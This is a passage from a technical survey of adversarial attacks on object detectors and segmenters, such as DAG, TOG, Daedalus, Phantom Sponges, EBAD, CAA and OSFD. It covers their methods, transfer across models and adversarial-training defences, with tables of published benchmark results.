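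Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, started from the observation that detectors and segmenters both classify many things in one image. They called these things targets. For a segmenter the targets are the pixels, and for a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN they are the proposals, the candidate boxes that the first stage passes to the second. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), tries to make every target wrong at once:

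1. Give each target a wrong label. DAG draws one random rearrangement of the classes per image, so if "dog" becomes "train", it does so for every dog in the picture.
2. Run the network on the current image and find the targets that it still labels correctly. Only these count in the next step.
3. For each of them, compute the change to the image that would raise the score of the assigned wrong class and lower the score of the correct one, and add these changes together.
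4. Rescale the total so that its largest entry is 0.5 brightness levels, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no target is correct, or until the attack reaches a limit of 150 rounds for detectors and 200 for segmenters.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$r_m = \sum_{n \in \text{still correct}} \big[\nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x_m, t_n) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x_m, t_n)\big], \qquad x_{m+1} = x_m + \frac{0.5}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m$$

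where f gives the class scores of target t_n, l_n is its correct label and l'_n the assigned wrong one.

Suppose DAG assigns the wrong label "train" to a proposal that scores 5.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "train". After some rounds the scores might be 2.8 for "dog", 2.5 for "train" and 3.0 for "person". The proposal is now labelled "person", so DAG stops working on it even though it never reached "train". DAG uses the assigned label only as a direction in which to push the scores. PGD with cross-entropy wastes effort on making wrong labels more wrong, which DAG avoids by dropping proposals once they are mislabelled.

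The rescaling keeps the steps a useful size when the gradients are very small or very large. It also keeps each pixel's change proportional to its gradient, so pixels that matter little hardly change, whereas PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, and the total change depends on how many rounds it takes. On a Faster R-CNN built on the VGG network, it took 41 rounds on average, and the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.4 levels out of 255.

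### From 300 proposals to 3,000

A detector's proposals depend on the image, whereas a segmenter labels the same pixels whatever the image shows. Faster R-CNN normally keeps about 300 proposals after its first round of NMS. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only these, the altered image could produce different proposals, which the network might classify correctly.

They solved this by attacking far more boxes than the detector would use. While computing the perturbation, they raised the IoU threshold of the first-stage NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, so that NMS deleted a proposal only if it nearly coincided with a more confident one. This left about 3,000 proposals per image, of which DAG used only those that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave its class a confidence above 0.1. Any box the detector was likely to propose on the altered image would then lie within a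 few pixels of one DAG had already attacked, and would probably get a wrong label too. The mAP after the attack fell steadily as the NMS threshold rose, which supports this explanation.

The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmenters, both in per cent. All the networks are about a decade old. The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image.

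| Network | Task | Clean | Attacked | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Detection | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, more training data | Detection | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | Detection | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, more training data | Detection | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |
| FCN, AlexNet | Segmentation | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
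| FCN, VGG | Segmentation | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |

A shuffled perturbation, which has the same changes in different places, did almost no harm, so the damage comes from the pattern rather than the amount of noise. The detectors trained on more data had lower mAP under attack, but two pairs of networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

Xie and colleagues also concluded that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmenters, because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. Their results only partly support this. The attack took an average of 47 rounds on the ZFNet detector and 32 on the AlexNet segmenter, but 41 on the VGG detector and 54 on the VGG segmenter.

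### TOG: one attack, several outcomes

DAG depends on proposals, so an attacker can't use it directly on a one-stage detector. It also gives the attacker little control over the outcome. Winter and colleagues classify it as a mislabelling attack, while Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, classify it as an arbitrary-output attack.

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that work on both kinds of detector and let the attacker choose the outcome. The attacker specifies the detections O* that the detector should report, then runs targeted PGD to reduce the detector's own loss with O* as the target.

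To make everything vanish, the attacker sets O* to the empty set. In YOLOv3, the detector that the report uses as its example, the localisation and classification losses apply only to boxes that should contain an object. With an empty O* there are none, so both are zero and only objectness is left:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(x, \varnothing) = -\sum_i \log(1 - C_i)$$

C_i is the objectness score of candidate i. A candidate with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum and one with a score of 0.1 adds 0.11, so lowering the sum lowers the scores. For fabrication, the attacker flips one sign to increase the same sum, which raises the objectness of every candidate until boxes cover the image.

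That is the later version of fabrication. The version in the original report instead increases the whole loss, measured against the detections on the clean image, which raises the objectness of empty boxes but also lowers that of boxes with real objects. On SSD512, a one-stage detector, the original version reduced mAP to 8.34%, and the later one reduced it to 0.50%.

To make the detector mislabel objects, the attacker sets O* to the detector's normal output with the classes changed, for example with every stop sign labelled as an umbrella. The attacker uses the full loss because its objectness and localisation parts keep the boxes in place while its classification part changes the labels. The new class can be the most or least likely wrong one. To cause an arbitrary error, the attacker increases the full loss relative to the correct answer.

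Chow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to about 8 levels and ran the attack for ten steps. The table shows mAP (%) on VOC, a standard photo dataset with 20 object classes.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| Arbitrary output | 0.56 | 0.74 | 2.64 |
| Vanishing | 0.32 | 6.23 | 0.14 |
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | 3.15 | 2.53 | 2.14 |
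| Mislabelling, least likely class | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

In this comparison, which detector was hardest to attack depended on the attacker's goal. Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector of the three, kept the most accuracy when the attacker accepted any error and the least when the attacker wanted objects to vanish. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors.

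In the same tests on Faster R-CNN, DAG reduced mAP to 3.56% with a largest pixel change of about 6 levels, but it took 8 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for TOG. Robust Adversarial Perturbation, which attacks the proposals' objectness scores and box coordinates, reduced mAP to 4.78% and took 4 seconds per image.

An mAP near zero does not tell us which outcome the attacker achieved, because missed objects, wrong classes and confident false boxes can all lower it. Chow and colleagues therefore define a success rate for each goal:

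- A vanishing attack succeeds on an object if no box in the new output overlaps the old one sufficiently, whatever its class.
- A fabrication attack succeeds on an image if the detector reports more boxes than before.
- A mislabelling attack succeeds on an object if a box is still in place and has the class that the attacker chose.

The fabrication measure is rather crude. It counts a single extra box as a success, but counts an attack that removes two real objects and invents two false ones as a failure. The mislabelling measure is more informative. When the attacker targeted the least likely class, fewer than 80% of objects received that label, although nearly all received a wrong one.

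Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation for vanishing, a single pattern that can be added to any image. For a small version of YOLOv3, the pattern took eight hours to make and about a thousandth of a second to apply. The attack lowered mAP from 83.43% to 14.16% on the larger version, but only to 46.17% on SSD512, so a fixed pattern is a good deal weaker than one computed for each image. Training each pattern required white-box access to the detector under attack, although Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because applying the pattern requires no access.

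### Boxes too small to overlap

The attacks described so far change the candidates' scores and let NMS run normally. But NMS keeps all boxes that barely overlap, and an attacker can exploit this.

Suppose two boxes each measure 10 by 10 pixels, and one is shifted 2 pixels to the right of the other. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the less confident one. If each box shrinks to 2 by 2 pixels about its own centre, the centres are still 2 pixels apart, so the boxes touch along one edge but don't overlap. Their IoU is then zero, and NMS keeps both.

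Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, turned this into an attack on YOLOv3, which produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image. They tried three objectives. All three raise the boxes' confidence, so that the boxes pass the confidence filter that comes before NMS. The first also lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes directly, but 10,647 boxes make about 57 million pairs. The second shrinks the boxes and moves their centres apart. The third only shrinks them:

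$$f_3 = \text{average over boxes of}\;\left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \Big(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\Big)^2\right]$$

Here c_i is a box's confidence, w_i and h_i are its width and height, and W and H are the image's width and height. The first term pulls the box's confidence towards 1, and the second pulls its area towards zero.

The third objective, which is the simplest, worked best. Wang and colleagues compared the three on ten images by testing whether an attack could reduce each objective's value by a given fraction from its starting point. For a 60% reduction, the attack succeeded on all ten images with the third objective, nine with the second and four with the first. The third was also the fastest, taking about 22 minutes per image, compared with 40 for the first.

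Even the weakest version of Daedalus made at least 90% of the reported boxes false, and the strongest reached 99.9%. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero for all but the weakest versions. Part of this drop occurs because Daedalus shrinks the boxes of real objects as well as inventing new ones. A 2 by 2 box inside a 10 by 10 object has an IoU of 0.04 with it, so it counts as a false detection even if it is in the middle of the object and names the right class.

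Stronger attacks needed much larger changes to the image. Average distortion grew almost fivefold when Wang and colleagues raised the required reduction from 50% to 60%. Changing the NMS threshold made little difference to the strong attacks. Soft-NMS, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help either, though Wang and colleagues tested it on only one image. Both versions of NMS rely on boxes overlapping, and the shrunken boxes don't overlap.

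### Phantom Sponges and the cost of extra boxes

Daedalus is obvious to anyone who looks at the detector's output. The attack in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) is meant to slow a detector down while it still finds most of the real objects, so that the attack can go unnoticed for longer. YOLO's network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the time NMS takes depends on how many boxes reach it, so the attack floods NMS with "phantom" boxes. It uses a universal perturbation, which an attacker can add to every frame of a video without further computation.

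The attacker minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{confidence}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first raises the confidence of weak candidates to the detection threshold, which was 0.25. A candidate at 0.10 contributes a shortfall of 0.15, and one at 0.30 contributes nothing because it already passes. The second shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus, so that NMS deletes fewer of them in each round. The third favors keeping a box close to each object that the detector found in the clean image.

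The first goal, getting more candidates to NMS, conflicts with the third, keeping the real objects detected. When Shapira and colleagues dropped the third goal, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. With weights of 0.7 on the first goal and 0.3 on the third, 13,800 candidates reached NMS and the detector found 56% of the original objects. When the third goal had some weight, the phantom objects appeared mostly at the sides of driving scenes, with few in the centre, where real objects usually appear.

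The version they judged best increased processing time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video test, the frame rate dropped from about 40 to 16 frames per second. A 45% increase in processing time would have reduced it only to about 28, so the slowdown varies with the set-up. Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector.

Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case cost of NMS as factorial in the number of boxes, but their own account of the procedure implies that it is quadratic. If no box overlaps another, NMS compares the first of n boxes with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2, and so on, which makes

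$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. For 10,000 boxes that is about 50 million, enough to delay a detector but nothing like a factorial.

It is also unclear how much shrinking the boxes contributes. Shapira and colleagues found that it made NMS take longer when the number of candidates was similar. *Overload* (Chen, 2024) found instead that the running time of NMS depends mainly on how many boxes enter it, and hardly at all on how many survive. If so, an attacker who only wants to cause delay can concentrate on producing more boxes, whatever their size.

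### ShiftAttack and misplaced boxes

Unlike Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, which prevent NMS from deleting boxes, ShiftAttack (2024) makes it delete the wrong ones. According to Winter and colleagues, the attack finds candidate boxes that fit an object poorly and raises their confidence until they replace the ones that fit well.

Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes for a pedestrian who fills 10 by 10 pixels. One fits exactly, with a confidence of 0.9. The other is 3.5 pixels too far to the right, with a confidence of 0.6. Their IoU is 65/135 = 0.48. With an NMS threshold of 0.45, the setting that Shapira and colleagues used for YOLO, NMS keeps the first box and deletes the second. If the attacker raises the second box's confidence to 0.95, NMS keeps that one and deletes the exact fit. The remaining box's IoU with the pedestrian is 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the pedestrian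 counts as missed and the box as a false positive.

In this example, the attacker changed only the order of the candidates' confidence scores, leaving every box in place and the pedestrian among the candidates. The output looks much less suspicious than thousands of tiny boxes because it still shows one pedestrian in roughly the right place. *NumbOD* (2025) attacks the predicted boxes more directly, shifting and compressing them and changing their classes.

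### Detectors without NMS

The attacks on NMS can't work on DETR, which doesn't use it. DETR first turns the image into a grid of features. An encoder then updates each position in the grid using information from other positions, and a decoder uses a fixed set of queries to produce the detections. In training, each real object is matched with exactly one query, so the network learns not to report it twice. The fixed number of queries also limits how many objects an attacker can make DETR invent.

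But the network still outputs classes and boxes, and a white-box attacker can still follow their gradients. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, AFOG. Like PGD, it increases the detector's loss in small steps, but it also learns a map that gives some parts of the image more weight than others, which concentrates the perturbation where the detector is most vulnerable. The "attention" in the title refers to this map, not the detector's own attention mechanism. AFOG normally aims to cause any error, but it has variants for vanishing and fabrication.

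Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve transformer-based detectors with images from COCO and report that it outperformed earlier attacks by up to 83%. With a budget of 8 and ten steps, it reduced mAP from 42.1% to 4.1% on a standard DETR and from 62.1% to 12.2% on EVA, a detector with over a billion parameters. In a set of example images in the paper's supplement, AFOG disrupts most classes but has trouble with "person" in two of the images.

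*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks the attention in DETR's encoder. Each position in the encoder's grid has a row of scores, one for every position, which the softmax function converts into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the position takes from each of the others. The attack selects the positions inside detected objects, creates a corrupted version of each position's row, and uses PGD to change the image until the real scores approach the corrupted ones. The objective does not include the detector's loss or output.

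Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways of corrupting a row of scores. Suppose one position's row holds scores of 4, 1, 0 and −1 for four positions, which gives the first 93% of the weight. The table shows what each method would aim for in this example. It also shows the mAP, in per cent, after each attack on DETR and on a version of DINO, a later detector from the same family.

| Target | Scores in the example | Weight on the first position | DETR mAP | DINO mAP |
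|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4, 1, 0, −1 | 93% | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, same budget | – | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion: make all scores equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reverse the order | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.4% | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: move the peak to the lowest position | −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0.7% | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: shuffle the scores | 0, −1, 4, 1 (one possibility) | 1.7% | 2.58 | 9.22 |

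All four targets beat AFOG's 4.1% on DETR, and three of the four beat its 7.3% on DINO. Because such different corruptions all work, Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the detectors are vulnerable to disturbed attention in general rather than to one particular way of disturbing it. DINO was vulnerable even though its encoder reads from a few learned positions instead of the whole grid.

The attack works best on the last encoder layer, whose output goes straight to the decoder. Attacking that layer alone left DETR with 0.97%, compared with 7.36% for the third layer alone and 1.03% for all six layers at once. Targeting the weights after softmax, instead of the scores before it, left 7.96%, because softmax passes on very little gradient when one position has nearly all the weight.

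The new attack also beat AFOG on a larger version of DETR, leaving 0.93% against AFOG's 5.2%, but on other versions of DINO its lead was smaller or reversed. With dispersion as the target in both tests, it left EVA with 11.56% against AFOG's 12.2%, while AFOG did slightly better on a DINO detector built on the ConvNeXt network, leaving 3.9% against 3.98%. The new attack's 1.44% on DINO is also the best result from four targets, whereas AFOG's figure is a single result. The lead on DETR is better supported, because the new attack did more damage with a quarter of the budget than AFOG did with all of it.

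## Do attacks on detectors work against models the attacker has not seen?

DAG, TOG and Daedalus compute their perturbations from the weights of the detector they attack. An attacker without those weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it transfers, but a perturbation fitted closely to one network often has little effect on another. Three later attacks, EBAD, CAA and OSFD, use different methods meant to improve transfer.

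### EBAD: several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several different detectors is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. The obvious way to find such a perturbation, running PGD on the sum of the surrogates' losses, works badly for detectors because each architecture has its own loss. Cai and colleagues, who introduced EBAD, found that in targeted attacks YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's, so PGD on the sum optimizes the perturbation almost entirely against YOLOv3. With a perturbation budget of 10, it fooled YOLOv3 in 91.5% of images and Faster R-CNN in only 27.9%.

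EBAD multiplies the loss of each of its N surrogates by a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{L_1 + \dots + L_N}{N\,L_i}$$

If two surrogates have losses of 60 and 1, EBAD gives them weights of 0.51 and 30.5, so both weighted losses are about 30.5. EBAD can then query the target a few times. It raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, recomputes the perturbation, and keeps the weight that best lowers the target's loss. The attacker needs access to that loss, which few real services would provide.

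Attacks transfer better when they are computed on more surrogate models. When Cai and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from one to five, the success rate rose from 31.3% to 68.9% on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and from 10.6% to 53.2% on DETR. The surrogates also need to include models that perform the target's task. Perturbations computed only on detectors rarely fooled a segmenter, but a single perturbation computed on both kinds of model fooled an unseen detector and an unseen segmenter at rates of 60% to 70%.

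### CAA: helper objects

Detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) exploits this with an attack called CAA. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to report a bird as a table. CAA looks up which objects appear most often with tables in ordinary photographs and finds chairs. It therefore also tries to turn a second bird into a chair, and may add a phantom chair nearby, at a typical size and distance. CAA starts without these helper objects and adds one at a time until the target reports a table, which takes at most six queries. It uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop.

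The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each method made the detector assign a chosen wrong class to a chosen object. The tests used 500 VOC images and a budget of 10, and all the methods used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates.

| Method | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of losses | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| EBAD, balanced weights, no queries | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
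| EBAD, balanced weights, up to 5 queries | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |
| CAA, up to 5 queries | 22.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 20.2 |

When EBAD could not query the target model, it did worse than CAA on three of the five detectors, so much of EBAD's lead comes from access to the target's loss.

### OSFD: distorted features

A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into maps of features, and further layers that turn the features into boxes and classes. The later layers vary a great deal, but many detectors share a backbone, such as ResNet-50. OSFD, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, therefore ignores the detector's output and attacks the backbone's features. It maximises

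$$\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \big(F_{ij}(T(x')) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2$$

where x is the clean image, x′ the altered one, and F_ij the j-th of the N_i feature values at stage i of the backbone. T randomly rotates, resizes and blurs the altered image, and k is a constant, usually 3.

Features are strong where there is an object and close to zero on empty background. Suppose a feature on a dog has the value 10. The comparison value is 3 × 10 = 30, so the squared difference starts at 400. The attack tries to increase this difference, and lowering the feature to 9 raises it to 441, so the attack weakens the feature. Just outside the dog, the clean feature is 0, so the comparison value is also 0. A slight rotation may move the dog's edge to that spot and raise the feature to 2. The squared difference is then 4, and it grows if the feature rises to 3, so the attack strengthens the feature.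 With weaker features on the dog and stronger ones just outside it, the detector misses the dog and draws stray boxes in the area around it.

Ding and colleagues computed perturbations on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. The perturbations lowered the mAP of DETR, which has the same backbone, from 62.3% to 0.1%, and that of YOLOX, which has a different backbone, from 71.7% to 11.9%.

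### Seven detectors and four attacks

These papers used different datasets and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues ran the three attacks and Phantom Sponges, the universal perturbation that floods NMS, under the same conditions. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO, using images from VOC2007. They left out patches and physical attacks, and found no recent vanishing attack with public code to include. EBAD queried only its own surrogates, so its results on the other five detectors measure only transfer.

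The table gives the fall in mAP as a percentage of the clean value, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. CAA and EBAD use ε = 30. Bold marks a detector that the attacker used as a surrogate. Swin is a family of transformer backbones, and the suffixes T and L stand for "tiny" and "large".

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD, queries to YOLOv3 | EBAD, queries to Faster R-CNN | CAA | Phantom Sponges |
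|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 75.8 | **91.3** | 70.4 | 67.3 | **74.5** | **69.3** | **92.1** | **16.0** |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 90.7 | **95.7** | 89.8 | **72.5** | **67.1** | **95.7** | 17.2 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 54.7 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 85.5 | 77.6 | **99.4** | 17.1 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
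| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 19.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

OSFD attacks computed on YOLOv3 cut mAP by more than 84% on every detector except DINO, whose mAP fell by 27.3%. CAA and EBAD seriously degraded the surrogate models they were computed on, but had much less effect on the newer detectors. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

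Winter and colleagues also measured separately how well detectors find objects and how well they name them. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a box counts as right if it is in the right place, whatever its label. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right class. If an image contains two dogs and a cat, and the detector places all three boxes correctly but calls one dog a horse, APloc is 100% and CSR is 67%.

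Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but a missed object lowers it too, because the ratio counts every real object. A large fall in CSR alone therefore doesn't prove that the detector is confusing classes. The next table shows the percentage falls in APloc and CSR, in that order, for six detectors. (The paper's row for Mask R-CNN duplicates the one for FCOS.)

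| Detector | CAA | EBAD, queries to YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.1 / 67.8 | 19.5 / 51.0 | 93.5 / 70.2 | 60.2 / 55.9 | 10.1 / 11.4 |
| FCOS | 24.9 / 24.1 | 16.8 / 29.2 | 95.8 / 69.1 | 87.1 / 61.3 | 11.8 / 9.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.7 / 80.7 | 21.3 / 52.9 | 95.2 / 66.0 | 91.5 / 65.9 | 11.4 / 10.0 |
| DETR | 35.2 / 28.7 | 20.1 / 34.3 | 93.9 / 66.7 | 92.0 / 66.4 | 12.5 / 8.3 |
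| YOLOX | 7.7 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 10.7 | 89.3 / 63.4 | 76.3 / 55.4 | 13.7 / 11.1 |
| DINO | 2.8 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 2.8 | 29.9 / 12.4 | 43.4 / 18.5 | 1.7 / 0.9 |

EBAD mostly changes labels, as intended, and OSFD mostly stops detectors from finding objects. CAA is also meant to change labels, and does so on its surrogate models, but it reduced DETR's ability to find objects more than its ability to label them. A transferred attack may therefore lower a detector's accuracy without causing the particular error the attacker needs.

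### Equal ε, unequal visibility

EBAD uses ε for the largest total change to any pixel, while CAA uses it for the size of each step. CAA's steps add up, so with ε = 10 the largest change averaged about 44 levels. OSFD with ε = 5 produced a largest change of 7.

Even the true largest change is a poor guide to what people notice, because it ignores how many pixels change and whether the changes fall on smooth sky or rough grass. Winter and colleagues therefore also used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the two images' internal activations in a network trained to classify pictures. Differences in these activations match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The researchers judged by eye that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and obvious above 0.3, but they did not test this formally.

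| Attack | Largest change (levels) | ℓ2 distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |

OSFD has the smallest maximum change but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at ε = 10. Part of this discrepancy probably comes from resizing, because Winter and colleagues measured OSFD's maximum change at the image size the attack uses, but its other distances after resizing the image back to its original size. VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so changing every value by 7 levels would give an ℓ2 distance of at most about 6,060, and the measured averages are well above that. At ε = 30, OSFD did more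 damage to unseen detectors than CAA and EBAD while altering the images less visibly.

### How fragile white-box success can be

Winter and colleagues left TOG out of the benchmark after finding that it lost most of its effect between two implementations of YOLOv3 that share a design but not their weights. On the implementation TOG was built for, the untargeted attack cut mAP from 78.72% to 1.88%. On the other, the same images cut it only from 75.84% to 59.47%. The vanishing version of the attack left mAP at 17.22% on the first and 66.87% on the second.

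TOG's weak transfer may be partly due to how it searches for perturbations. When Ding and colleagues added momentum and random resizing to TOG, two standard ways to improve transfer, perturbations computed on VFNet reduced DETR's mAP to 4.6%.

AFOG, the attack that Yahn and colleagues designed for transformer-based detectors, lost much of its effect when Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. AFOG resizes each image before computing the perturbation. With a budget of 30, DETR's mAP was 13.23% at that size but 66.56% at the original dimensions. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can average away a finely tuned pattern. A camera system that rescales its frames might therefore undo such an attack even without a defence.

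### Does a shared backbone explain transfer?

OSFD attacks transferred better when the surrogate, the model used to craft the attack, had a backbone similar to the target's. Attacks crafted on Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone reduced the mAP of DINO, which has a larger Swin backbone, by 40.2%. The other two surrogates, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, reduced it by 27.3% and 15.4%. Attacks crafted on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the mAP of FCOS and DETR, which also use ResNet-50, by at least 93%, and that of YOLOv3 and YOLOX by about 70%.

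In a case reported by Cai and colleagues, the backbone mattered more than the rest of the design in whether an attack transferred between segmenters. PGD on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced DeepLabv3 with the same backbone to 5.05% mIoU, but left another PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101 at 24.18%.

But a shared family can't fully explain DINO's results. The attack from Mask R-CNN did far more damage to detectors with unrelated backbones than to DINO, and DETR lost 89.8%. A Swin backbone doesn't protect a detector by itself either, since Mask R-CNN lost 85.5% to the attack from YOLOv3. DINO also differs from Mask R-CNN in its size, later layers and training, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

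Transfer also depends on the type of attack. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked DETR's output rather than its features. Their perturbations transferred well between versions of DETR with different ResNet backbones, but poorly to Faster R-CNN. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target among systems that judge whether an image is fake. An identical backbone helped transfer most for one attack, and shared training data helped most for another. The study also warns that a detector may be vulnerable to attacks from one surrogate even if attacks from another rarely succeed.

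DINO's design alone does not stop attacks made on another model, although Winter and colleagues concluded that none of their attacks could compromise modern detectors without access to them. In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues tested whether their attack on the encoder's attention transferred between DETR and a version of DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones. Perturbations made on DETR cut DINO's mAP from 49.2% to 12.19%, and those made on DINO cut DETR's from 42.1% to 12.35%. AFOG also transferred despite its sensitivity to resizing, cutting DINO's mAP to 17.81% and DETR's to 13.20%. These figures use COCO's stricter mAP, so they can't be compared directly with those of Winter and colleagues.

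The version with the Swin-L backbone has held up better. Jayasundara and colleagues, using about half the budget of five older surrogate attacks they list, lowered its mAP from 56.8% on clean images to 1.44% with a white-box attack. The older attacks lowered it only to between 42.3% and 50.7%, so its resistance seems to depend largely on the attacker lacking a good surrogate. Neither paper reports an attack from another detector with the same Swin-L backbone. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which ran white-box attacks on detectors from 61 configurations, found only a slight advantage for transformer backbones in general.

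### Training detectors on attacked images

Winter and colleagues also tested adversarial training as a defence. They attacked the VOC2007 training images, fine-tuned YOLOv3 on them for 50 epochs, and measured its mAP on clean and attacked test images. The table gives the results in per cent, with OSFD computed on YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
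|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% CAA | 73.1 | 67.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
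| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD images gave the best general protection of any single attack, but left the detector weak against strong EBAD images. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images at ε = 50 raised mAP on such EBAD images from 53.5% to 64.8%, while lowering it by half a point on clean images and hardly at all on OSFD images. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different effects, since OSFD mainly disrupts finding objects and EBAD mainly disrupts naming them. The same mixture raised Faster R-CNN's mAP against EBAD from 51.5% to 62.1%.

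Mixing clean images into the attacked training set generally reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. When a quarter of the training images had CAA perturbations instead of all of them, clean mAP rose by 2 points, but mAP against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%. Training on OSFD was less sensitive to the mix, and the detector still reached 64.1% against OSFD with a quarter of the images attacked.

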